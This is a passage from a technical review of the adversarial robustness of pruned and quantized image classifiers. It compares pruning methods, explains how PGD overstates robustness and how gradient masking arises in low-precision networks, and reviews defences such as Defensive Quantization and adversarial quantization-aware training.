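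LAMP raised the robust accuracy of magnitude pruning by 2.4 to 6.9 points on ResNet-18 and by 4.6 to 5.6 points on VGG-16. At 99% sparsity on ResNet-18, it cut HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning from 8.8 points to 1.8. LAMP's formula, which takes almost no computation, therefore achieved most of what HYDRA gains by learning a score for every weight.

At the same sparsity, magnitude pruning with LAMP also beat five of the ten methods on each architecture. Two of these, MAD and the method that searches for robust subnetworks among random weights, are poor comparisons because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce their published results. Another, by Li, Wang and colleagues, also prunes by magnitude. LAMP's wins over TwinRep on ResNet-18, by 0.9 points, and over the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues on VGG-16, by 1.8 points, are more informative.

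LAMP also beat PwoA by a wide margin on both networks. PwoA finetunes the pruned network to imitate the dense one, without adversarial training. It started from the same dense ResNet-18 as HARP and matched HARP at 90% sparsity, with 45.35% accuracy under attack, but fell to 28.95% at 99% sparsity. Its clean accuracy there was still 76.33%, so testing only on clean images would have missed most of the loss in robustness.

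Better layer sparsities help other methods too. When Zhao and Wressnegger used LAMP's layer sparsities in the ADMM method, the accuracy of a 99% sparse VGG-16 under PGD rose from 37.54% to 46.39%.

*Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (2024) concludes that the pruning criterion has minimal impact after finetuning, which seems too strong for very sparse networks. In a WideResNet with equal sparsity in every layer, Sehwag and colleagues found that pruning by learned scores beat pruning by weight magnitude by only 1.4 points under PGD at 90% sparsity, but by 5.4 at 95% and 11.2 at 99%.

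### How much PGD overstated robustness

For several methods, the original papers gave only PGD results at some of the sparsities in the benchmark. When Piras and colleagues tested these methods with AutoAttack, the scores were 1.70 to 6.37 points lower. TwinRep's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity fell from 49.30% under PGD to 42.93% under AutoAttack, and FlyingBird's fell from 50.97% to 46.49%. The smallest gap, for the ADMM method with filters removed, understates the drop because it compares a published score at 93.75% sparsity with a retest at 90%.

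These gaps do not isolate the attack, since Piras and colleagues had trained the networks again. Zhao and Wressnegger ran both attacks on the same networks, which gives a cleaner measurement. Their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 cover standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant that puts more weight on images the network misclassifies:

| Training loss | Dense, PGD | Dense, AutoAttack | 99% sparse, PGD | 99% sparse, AutoAttack |
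|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.05% | 45.30% | 50.41% | 45.58% |
| TRADES | 53.21% | 49.48% | 50.25% | 45.53% |
| MART | 53.72% | 46.39% | 51.21% | 44.89% |

PGD overestimated the robustness of the pruned networks by 4.7 to 6.3 points and of the dense networks by 3.7 to 7.3 points. Because these errors are similar, pruning appears to reduce robustness by about the same amount under PGD and AutoAttack. However, the ranking of the training losses differs between the two attacks. Among the pruned networks, MART was the best under PGD and the worst under AutoAttack.

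An error of this size can also hide or reverse a small advantage. Under PGD, FlyingBird+ at 80% sparsity beat its dense counterpart by 0.60 points at each network's best epoch. Under AutoAttack, Chen and colleagues measured 47.06% for FlyingBird+ and 47.41% for the dense network. Plain FlyingBird scored 47.55%, but its 0.14-point lead over the dense network is too small to mean much. At the final epoch, when the dense network had overfitted, FlyingBird+ still led by 2.5 points.

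All these networks were adversarially trained, so the gaps are a poor guide to how much PGD overstates the robustness of ordinarily trained networks, such as those in *Domain-Aware Pruning*.

### The best method depends on the budget

AutoAttack at 8/255 measures robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget. To measure it at every budget in one run, Piras and colleagues used HO-FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest change to each image that makes the network misclassify it. If three images need changes of 3/255, 7/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is 100% at a budget of 2/255, 67% at 5/255 and 33% at 8/255. They tuned the attack separately for each pruned network on 2,048 images and ran it on the remaining images.

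On CIFAR-10, HARP was the most robust of the three leading methods at small perturbation budgets, and HYDRA was the most robust at large ones. FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget most papers use.

Clean accuracy explains part of this, because each curve starts there. For ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, clean accuracy is 83.38% for HARP, 80.69% for FlyingBird and 76.74% for HYDRA. At a perturbation size of 8/255, HARP has lost 38 points and HYDRA 33. A developer who expects only very small perturbations might therefore prefer HARP, even where FlyingBird has the higher benchmark score.

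### Beyond small images

The results on SVHN are erratic. FlyingBird's ResNet-18 scored 39.81% at 90% sparsity but 47.43% at 95%, and several methods failed to train. Many of the original programs did not support SVHN, so Piras and colleagues extended them. They drew their main conclusions from CIFAR-10.

The published scores were also hard to reproduce on CIFAR-10. Their scores were about 5 points below the published ones for MAD and about 15 points below for the random-weight method. They measured the random-weight method at 14.31% on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and 26.99% on VGG-16. The S2AP experiments found almost the reverse, with 34.42% on ResNet-18 and 13.17% on VGG-16. Neither set of scores is strong evidence of what the method can do.

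Piras and colleagues also tested HARP and HYDRA on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. HARP scored 23.35% at 90% sparsity, 22.88% at 95% and 12.56% at 99%, about two to three points above HYDRA at each level. They gave no score for the dense network, but Zhao and Wressnegger reported 28.79% for their dense ResNet-50, 22.57% after HARP removed 90% of the weights and 11.24% after it removed 99%. Pruning lowers the score much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 has far more capacity than it needs to sort tiny images into ten classes. The S2AP paper reports 36.82% for what is evidently the same dense ResNet-50, so ImageNet scores from different papers can't be safely compared.

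Transformers have barely been tested. Piras, Zhao and colleagues pruned their small vision transformer with HYDRA, and it scored 26.45% at 20% sparsity and 25.27% at 40%. They did not use HARP, because the way it learns layer sparsities does not directly suit transformers.

The benchmark networks are also far from the most robust available. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a dense WideResNet-70-16 at 71.1% on CIFAR-10 under the same attack and budget. Piras and colleagues did not test a pruned network of that kind, but developers can add networks to their leaderboard by running the benchmark's code and submitting the results for the team to check. The team also accepts better versions of the networks it failed to reproduce.

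### Pruned networks on faulty chips

A pruned network may also lose weights it was meant to keep. On some low-power chips, a defect can fix a stored weight permanently at zero. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated such stuck-at-zero faults in a small convolutional network for MNIST. They trained it with PGD, removed up to 80% of its weights by magnitude and retrained it. They then set randomly chosen surviving weights to zero, with no further training. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3, as an average over five runs with its standard deviation:

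| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.17 ± 0.92% | 60.47 ± 29.54% |
| 20% | 92.25 ± 1.52% | 71.07 ± 10.55% |
| 40% | 91.26 ± 1.27% | 81.07 ± 4.67% |
| 60% | 92.32 ± 1.27% | 78.95 ± 7.37% |
| 80% | 89.59 ± 1.28% | 54.82 ± 17.83% |

A stuck-at-zero fault sets a weight to zero, as pruning does. But removing 80% of the weights by magnitude and retraining lowered the score by less than two points, whereas zeroing 40% at random without retraining lowered it by about 31. Which weights are zeroed and whether the network is retrained evidently matter far more than the number of zeros.

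Moderately pruned networks appear to tolerate faults better than the dense network, but the results vary too much between runs to confirm this. With 80% of the remaining weights faulty, every network's accuracy was close to chance.

As faults accumulated, adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy earlier than ordinarily trained ones, and the difference became clear beyond a 20% fault rate. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training places the decision boundary far from the training images and that faults push it back towards them, but they did not test this explanation. They used only FGSM and PGD attacks, so AutoAttack might lower the scores in the table.

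## Low precision as a defence and the problem of hidden gradients

Rounding looks like a natural defence against changes to an image because it should erase any change that is small enough. Suppose a network stores its activations in steps of 0.1. If an attacker's change to the image raises an activation from 0.52 to 0.54, the network stores 0.5 both times, and the later layers receive the same value.

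Rounding the activations also makes the attacker's gradients zero almost everywhere, as it does in training. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if a slightly larger change to the image would raise an activation from 0.54 to 0.56, and so its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. In that case, rounding has made the attack harder to find without making the image any safer.

Attackers can use the straight-through estimator, which ignores rounding when it computes gradients, but these gradients can lead them to change the wrong activation. For example, a binary network might round two activations, 0.9 and 0.1, to +1 because both are positive, then add them to a score with weights 1 and 0.8. An attacker who wants to lower the score, but can reduce only one activation by 0.2, would choose the first because its larger weight gives it a larger estimated gradient. But 0.7 still rounds to +1, so the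 score does not change. Lowering the second to −0.1 would have flipped it to −1 and cut the score by 1.6.

### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking covers all such cases, where gradients vanish, explode or mislead although adversarial examples exist. Steps in the network's function can cause it, and so can randomness or badly scaled scores. Some standard checks can reveal it:

- A black-box attack leaves lower accuracy than a white-box attack with the same budget. The white-box attacker knows more, so this order means that the white-box attack is failing.
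- More attack steps do not lower accuracy, even though many images remain unbroken.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate. The pruning defence from 2018 failed this check.

A network can pass one check and fail another, and passing them all does not prove that its gradients are sound.

### Binary networks

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, made an early case for low precision as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks whose hidden layers had only +1 and −1 as weights and activations. One version also multiplied the hidden activations by a small learned number, to offset the large values that binary weights produce. These are the accuracies on MNIST for the largest networks:

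| Network | White-box FGSM, budget 0.1 | White-box FGSM, budget 0.3 | Black-box FGSM, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with learned scale | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network was much less robust than the full-precision one under the black-box attack, which used examples made on a small substitute network, although it looked far more robust under the white-box attack. The black-box attack left it with half the accuracy that the white-box attack did. The learned scale removed the whole white-box advantage while keeping the weights binary, so the advantage came from the size of the numbers.

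Galloway and colleagues recognized this themselves. In one of their plain binary networks, the class scores were about four times as large as in the scaled or full-precision versions. Scores that large can make the gradient of the loss vanish, the same failure that Croce and Hein later found in PGD. Galloway and colleagues also suspected that the jagged gradients of a binary network caused a second kind of masking, which they thought would be harder to overcome.

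They also tried random rounding, in which one layer drew new binary weights at random each time the network ran, so an iterative attack faced a slightly different network at every step. After 100 steps of a targeted C&W attack, which aims at a chosen wrong class, the smallest such network kept 71% accuracy, while nearly all the full-precision networks fell to 0%. The smallest network's accuracy fell to 38% after 1,000 steps, and averaging the gradient over many random draws would probably lower it further. Even after adversarial training, the smallest random network scored only 56% under the black-box attack, compared with 95.8% for a full-precision network of the same size.

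### A 2-bit defence under a black-box test

Rakin and colleagues proposed another defence in 2018, combining adversarial training with activations that pass through tanh before rounding. Lin, Gan and Han reimplemented it in *Defensive Quantization* (2019), using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained a full-precision network and a 2-bit network with ReLU6, which replaces negative values with 0 and caps the rest at 6. They generated the black-box adversarial examples with a separately trained VGG-16.

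| Network, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

With tanh, the low-precision network's white-box accuracy was 20 points higher than the full-precision network's, in line with the original claim. It was also 9 points higher than the same network's black-box accuracy, although white-box attacks should normally be stronger. The ReLU6 network used the same number of bits, but its white-box accuracy was lower than its black-box accuracy, so Lin and colleagues blamed tanh more than rounding. This is plausible because tanh flattens quickly. At an input of 3, its slope is about 1% of its slope at 0, so gradients shrink as they pass back through each layer.

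Gradient masking can occur without low precision. When Lin and colleagues adversarially trained a wide ResNet with single-step FGSM, it kept 94.18% accuracy under white-box FGSM, close to its clean accuracy, but examples made on another network fooled it far more often. Adding a random step before each FGSM step during training restored the usual pattern, in which white-box attacks succeed more often than transferred ones.

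### Weights and activations tested separately

The binary and tanh networks both had rounded activations, which left open whether rounding the weights alone has any effect. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained networks with 1 to 4 bits for the weights only, or for both weights and activations. They kept the first and last layers in full precision.

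They used three gradient attacks, FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and C&W, and two attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs. ZOO changes one pixel at a time by a small amount and compares the outputs. SPSA changes all pixels at once in random directions and combines many such measurements. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a budget of about 0.03, while C&W and ZOO looked for small changes without a fixed limit. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

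| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | C&W | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights only | 88% | 11% | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 66% | 66% | 11% | 16% | 56% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 0% | 83% |

Rounding only the weights made no difference to robustness, even at 1 bit. Rounding the activations to 1 bit as well made the network look strong against FGSM and BIM, but SPSA reduced its accuracy to 16% with about the same budget and less information about the network. The 2-bit network's apparent robustness also depended heavily on the choice of attack, since ZOO barely lowered its accuracy and SPSA reduced it to zero.

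Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's failure to its tiny one-pixel changes. Most of these changes leave every rounded activation unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. Others push an activation over a rounding step, which makes the estimate very large. Gradient masking can therefore weaken even an attack that never computes a gradient inside the network. SPSA works better on a jagged function because it combines measurements of many larger changes.

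The fully binary network still had 16% accuracy under SPSA, and 40% on SVHN, where the full-precision network had 1%. Some of this accuracy could have been real robustness, or SPSA might have missed adversarial examples.

### Rescaling the scores

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, used a better attack to remove nearly all of the remaining accuracy in similar networks. These were binary networks on CIFAR-10 that had seemed to resist 20-step PGD at 8/255. A ResNet-18 with binary weights kept 26.98% accuracy under PGD, and 17.91% after 20 random restarts, while its full-precision counterpart kept none.

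They then ran checks that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had proposed in 2018. More steps did not improve the attack, and adversarial examples made on the full-precision network worked better than the white-box attack. A larger perturbation budget helped, as it would on a network with sound gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan attributed this last result to the random step at the start of PGD.

To find the cause, they wrote the gradient that the attacker uses as a product. If all the scores are multiplied by a positive number β before the loss is computed, the gradient is

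∇ₓL = β · (p − y)ᵀ · J.

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J describes how each score responds to each pixel. If p is almost equal to y, the gradient is close to zero, whatever J is. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 120, the other has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so p equals y and the gradient is exactly zero. Scaling the scores by β = 1/30 reduces the lead to 4, which gives the other class a probability of 1.8% and makes the gradient usable again. The scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the attacker is still attacking the same classifier.

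Some input gradients in the binary-weight ResNet-18 were zero. If all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have nonzero gradients, the vector of gradient signs has an L2 norm of about 55.4, the square root of 3,072. The average norm for this network was 43.9. If each affected image had a gradient of zero everywhere, PGD had no direction to follow on about a fifth of the images.

Gupta and Ajanthan chose β in two ways. One sets it from the average singular value of J, then adjusts it if the correct class is still too close to a probability of 1. The other tries 100 values for each image and takes the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the image. Both are cheap, and the first had these effects on PGD:

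| Binary network | Ordinary PGD | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weights only | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, weights only | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |

Under Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, the two networks with binary activations had accuracies of 21.45% and 16.67%. A gradient-free attack can reveal gradient masking, but a network's accuracy under it may still greatly overstate the network's robustness. Rescaling also affected CLEVER, the attack-free robustness estimate that Guo and colleagues used for pruned networks, lowering the binary-weight ResNet-18's score from 0.86 to 0.35.

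Binary weights alone caused masking in Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments but not in those of Bernhard and colleagues, probably because Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary, including the last, which produces the scores. They found no masking on ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and rescale the others, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely. This agrees with the effect of the learned scale in the 2017 experiments. Binary weights hide gradients when they inflate the scores, and a single rescaling can undo that.

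### 8-bit networks on small devices

Few devices run binary networks, while 8-bit ones are common. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested image classifiers for microcontrollers, which have too little memory for ordinary networks. They used PTQ to convert full-precision networks to 16 and 8 bits, for both weights and activations. The software format for these devices does not allow exact gradients, so they ran only black-box attacks directly on the quantized networks. They also made examples on the full-precision network and tried them on the other two. These are the results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10:

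| Test | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack (ℓ∞), run on each network | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack (ℓ∞), examples from the 32-bit network | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| ZOO, run on each network | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| ZOO, examples from the 32-bit network | 24.7% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| AutoAttack, examples from the 32-bit network | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

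Direct attacks had little effect on the 8-bit network, but the same attacks did much more damage when the examples came from the full-precision network. ZOO, applied directly, did not change any pixels in the 8-bit network's images, whereas AutoAttack examples from the full-precision network reduced its accuracy to less than 10%. Square Attack relies on changes in the output to identify which random changes to the input help, but a coarsely rounded network often returns exactly the same output. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients by making small changes to the input, 88% of the entries were zero for the 8-bit network, compared with 70% for the 32-bit one.

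They also concluded that lower precision moves images farther from the decision boundary. Part of their evidence comes from Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original. It needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.38 on the 8-bit network and only 0.19 on the 32-bit one. But AutoAttack's changes had an average ℓ2 size of only 0.17 and fooled the 8-bit network on about 90% of images, so Boundary Attack had missed much smaller changes that could fool the network.

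### Attacks made at one precision and used at another

Transfer attacks often fail between networks of different precision. Bernhard and colleagues found that examples from FGSM, BIM and SPSA transferred poorly in both directions between full-precision and low-precision networks. They attributed this partly to rounding, which can map a clean and an attacked activation to the same value and so cancel the change, and partly to gradients, which pointed in nearly perpendicular directions in networks of different precision.

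How far an example goes past the decision boundary seems to matter most for transfer. DeepFool, C&W (ℓ2) and Boundary Attack all search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their examples end just past the boundary of the full-precision network. On the small-device ResNet, these examples left the 8-bit copy with 78.4%, 75.7% and 69.7% accuracy, respectively. AutoAttack's main searches instead raise the loss as far as the perturbation budget allows, and its examples transferred almost completely. Bernhard and colleagues saw the same effect when they required C&W to favour the wrong class by a clear margin. This took larger changes but improved transfer, except where a fully binary network was involved.

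Costa and Pinto measured a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of their 32-bit and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks, meaning the gradients were perpendicular. This result is harder to interpret, because the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack examples made from one reduced the other's accuracy to 8.0%. Either the measurement is unreliable, or attacks can transfer without aligned gradients.

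Bernhard and colleagues tried to use the poor transfer of adversarial examples as a defence. They combined one full-precision network with four quantized ones into an ensemble that gave an answer on CIFAR-10 only when at least four networks agreed. The ensemble answered on 87% of clean images. When the attacker ran C&W on the full-precision network, 60% of the resulting examples were harmless or produced no answer. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledged that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the network.

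### Small pixel changes and visible patches

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, still describe low precision as a partial defence. They attacked ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet with FGSM, PGD, FGSM with momentum, and AutoAttack. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than the 32-bit one at small budgets, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the budget grew.

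Their PGD attack was probably too weak to distinguish robustness from gradient masking. At a budget of 0.03, networks with ordinary training had 3.21% accuracy in full precision, 8.32% after PTQ and 52.64% after QAT. A score above 50% without adversarial training resembles the results that gradient masking produced in binary networks. The attack also left an adversarially trained full-precision network with 74.53% accuracy, while comparable networks in other studies score about 50% on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same budget.

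Guesmi and colleagues then tested adversarial patches, small visible squares whose pixels can take any value while the rest of the image stays unchanged. The argument that rounding erases small changes does not apply here, because only the patch's area is limited. They optimized the patches on 32-bit networks, then tested quantized networks on images containing them. A patch of 6 × 6 pixels covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

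LAVAN patches fooled a 32-bit VGG-16 on 87.17% of images and a 2-bit version on 76.67%, while the success rate of GAP patches fell from 95.71% to 48.90%. Against two ResNets on ImageNet, LAVAN succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of images at 32 bits but only 50% to 66% at 2 bits. Low precision thus weakened some patches considerably, and some of the 2-bit results fall below the success rate of more than 70% that the paper claims. But these patches were made for a different network, and a patch optimized on the 2-bit network itself might succeed more often.

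Adversarial patches produce strong local activations, which remained visible in the feature maps even at 2 bits. Moving a patch by 18 pixels or rotating it by 30 degrees lowered its success against a 2-bit ResNet-56 by only about three points.

The QADT-R defence trains a network on patches made under simulated rounding, picks a new bit width at each training step, and adds noise to the gradients. On a 2-bit ResNet on CIFAR-10, the LAVAN attack's success rate was 19.3% with QADT-R, compared with 39.7% with ordinary training on patches. For kinds of patch absent from training, the rates were 21.0% with QADT-R and 65.3% with ordinary patch training. However, a separate ablation experiment gives 31.3% for the complete method at 2 bits, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Because the added noise is meant to disrupt an attacker's optimization, it is especially important to check for gradient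 masking.

### What survives a sound test

Adversarially trained networks allow a fairer comparison because they keep enough accuracy at 8/255 for differences to show. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained one full-precision ResNet-18 and three with binary weights, then attacked each with several methods. The lowest accuracy under any attack was 47.17% for the full-precision network and between 39.34% and 42.14% for the binary ones. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the 2-bit ReLU6 network, which showed no sign of masking, was 1.6 points less accurate than the full-precision network under the white-box attack and 6.1 points less accurate under the black-box attack.

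At 1 or 2 bits, the apparent gain at this budget disappears under a sound test, and the network may be somewhat less robust than the original. The 8-bit ResNet had a 2.7-point advantage under transferred AutoAttack examples, but an attack tuned to that network might remove it. There is better evidence that a quantized copy resists many examples that only just fool the original, although an attacker can often overcome this with a slightly larger change. Rounding may also give real protection against changes too small to move the stored activations, but none of these experiments establishes how much. A proof that no permitted change alters the prediction could settle this for a given image without relying on any attack.

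## How rounding errors grow through the layers

Rounding can erase or enlarge a small change to an activation. If a network rounds activations to the nearest multiple of 0.25, it stores both 0.30 and 0.35 as 0.25, so a change from one to the other disappears. But 0.38 is just past the halfway point of 0.375, so the network stores it as 0.50. Rounding therefore enlarges the change from 0.30 to 0.38 from 0.08 to 0.25.

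Later layers can enlarge such a jump. If the next two layers each double their input, the difference between the clean and the attacked activation develops like this:

| Attacker's change | Precision | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Full | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | Rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | Full | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.08 | Rounded | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

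In a real layer, thousands of activations shift at once. If a few cross a rounding threshold, the next layer can amplify the resulting jumps and push more activations across their own thresholds.

Rounding should therefore help against small perturbations and hurt against larger ones, provided that most activations lie close to a stored value. If stored values are 0.25 apart and an activation sits at 0.25, rounding removes any change below 0.125 but roughly doubles a change just above it. If activations are spread evenly between stored values, rounding doesn't protect against small changes. A shift of 0.05 then pushes one activation in five across a rounding threshold, and each of these moves by 0.25. The average change is still 0.05, but the ℓ2 norm of the change across all activations more than doubles.

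### Measuring the growth

To see what happens in practice, Lin and colleagues attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They compared the activations after the first layer of a wide ResNet, using the distance

D = ‖A − A_adv‖₂ / ‖A‖₂,

where A holds the activations for the clean image and A_adv those for the attacked one. Rounding both to 3 bits reduced D at small budgets and increased it above about 3/255. The early reduction makes sense if many activations are small. A 3-bit grid from 0 to 6 has steps of about 0.86, so every activation below 0.43 becomes zero and small changes to it vanish.

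The usual budget of 8/255 is above that crossover in the first layer. In a VGG-16, D also grew with depth, and grew more with fewer bits. A perturbation small enough for rounding to suppress near the input can therefore grow large enough for rounding to amplify deeper in the network.

With 5-bit activations, a VGG-16 and a wide ResNet kept their clean accuracy but lost 25.3 and 9.2 points under FGSM at 8/255. FGSM overstates how robust the full-precision models were, since PGD reduced the wide ResNet's accuracy to 1%. Low precision also reduced accuracy on adversarial examples generated from a separate VGG-16, so the loss was not limited to white-box FGSM.

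In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) found the predicted gain at a much smaller budget. They trained ResNet-20 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 1/255. Reducing the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33.47 points, compared with 7.31 points for the weights. Guesmi and colleagues saw a similar gain at small budgets on ImageNet. Gradient masking could also produce some of these gains, so their size does not reliably measure how much perturbation the rounding removed.

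At 8 bits, both effects should nearly disappear, because the steps are about 36 times finer than at 3 bits over the same range. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested this on networks that classify imagined movements from electrical brain signals (EEG). They used recordings from nine people, three training runs, and PGD with 20 steps and five restarts. At a budget of 0.005 on the standardized signal, accuracy was:

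| Network | Clean, 32-bit | PGD, 32-bit | PGD, 8-bit PTQ | PGD, 8-bit QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 57.39% | 22.83% | 22.57% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | 57.73% | 42.39% | 42.08% | not reported |

Guessing would score 25% on this four-class task, and EEGNet was already below that. ShallowConvNet is the better test because it still had accuracy to lose, and 8-bit rounding lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Gradient masking is unlikely here because adversarial examples made on the 32-bit EEGNet were nearly as effective against the 8-bit copy as direct attacks were. Rehman and Shafique simulated the rounding for these attacks, then ran the PTQ networks on a small Nvidia computer, where 95% to 98% of the predictions matched the simulation.

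### Defensive Quantization

If stretching is what makes rounding harmful, a network whose layers do not stretch their inputs should suffer less. Defensive Quantization, the method of Lin and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, the sum runs over the network's weight matrices W, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, every singular value of W is 1, so W does not lengthen any perturbation. A singular value σ adds (σ² − 1)² to the sum. A value of 2 adds 9, while a value of 0.5 adds only 0.56, so the penalty is much larger for stretching by a factor of two than for shrinking by the same factor. The penalty is computed from the matrix product, so training does not require computing the singular values.

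ResNets need another change because each block adds its input to the output of its layers, which can double a perturbation even if the layers don't amplify it. Lin and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average.

A convolutional layer can still stretch a perturbation despite the penalty, which treats each filter as one row of a matrix. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) lists this approximation as a shortcoming. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 triples a uniform change in brightness, even though its row has length 1, because neighbouring patches overlap. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel after the convolution, can also stretch a perturbation, and the penalty does not account for this.

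To choose β, Lin and colleagues trained wide ResNets with 4-bit activations. Accuracy under attack rose until β reached 0.002, then slowly fell, which they attributed to excessive regularization. Clean accuracy was more stable. They also tested three weaker settings at every bit width from 1 to 5. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255:

| Training | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
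|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| β = 0.0003 | 41.8% | 39.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
| β = 0.0006 | 45.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| β = 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

Even the weakest penalty removed most of the damage from rounding. The strongest of the three raised the full-precision network by 9.8 points and rounding added at most 2.7 more, so most of the benefit came from the penalty. β = 0.001 was the only setting at which rounding helped at every bit width. At β = 0.0003, it helped only at 1 bit.

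The penalty also raised clean accuracy at low precision. With 1-bit activations, the ordinary network classified 42.0% of clean images correctly, and the network with β = 0.001 classified 95.8%. Rounding perturbs the activations, so layers that amplify an attacker's changes can also amplify rounding errors. The penalty also keeps activations in a narrower range. When Lin and colleagues capped 4-bit activations at 1 instead of 6, an ordinary ResNet lost about one percentage point of clean accuracy, while one trained with the penalty lost none.

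The results under PGD are much less favourable. At 8/255, a wide ResNet with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002 had 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for the ordinary full-precision network. At 2/255 the accuracies were 62% and 56%, but the formula for the number of steps gave PGD only two at that budget. A longer attack might shrink the gap in the range where rounding should help most.

Defensive Quantization was more useful when added to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised a PGD-trained network's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 44% to 50%, and its clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of a network trained on single-step attacks with a random start from 30% to 47%. The comparison networks had full precision and no penalty, so it is unclear whether rounding contributed to these gains.

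Lin and colleagues also concluded that the method consistently improves black-box robustness, but their CIFAR-10 results do not fully support this. On PGD examples from a separate VGG-16 at 8/255, the method raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 83% to 86% but lowered the accuracy of the network without adversarial training from 64% to 50%.

### Adversarial training with simulated rounding

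Adversarial training is easy to combine with QAT. PGD attacks the network with its rounding switched on, and the straight-through estimator supplies the gradients for both the attack and the weight updates. The network therefore trains on examples that exploit its rounding errors. Adversarial training in full precision never produces such examples.

Li and colleagues compared this with simpler combinations in ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Each pair gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

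| Starting weights | Method | W4A4 | W8A8 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | PTQ | 76.16% / 47.84% | 76.95% / 46.58% | 77.06% / 46.43% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary QAT | 88.95% / 0.10% | 90.48% / 0.03% | 90.93% / 0.00% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarial QAT | 76.18% / 48.48% | 77.41% / 47.36% | 77.46% / 46.34% |
| Ordinarily trained | Adversarial QAT | 64.95% / 50.29% | 67.23% / 36.89% | 70.65% / 41.25% |
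| Random | Adversarial QAT | 72.17% / 45.83% | 74.41% / 46.79% | 76.30% / 46.83% |

Quantization-aware training (QAT) on clean images removed nearly all the robustness of an adversarially trained network. The 32-bit column shows the same loss without any rounding, so the training caused it. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would see it rise by about 12 points and might think the network had improved.

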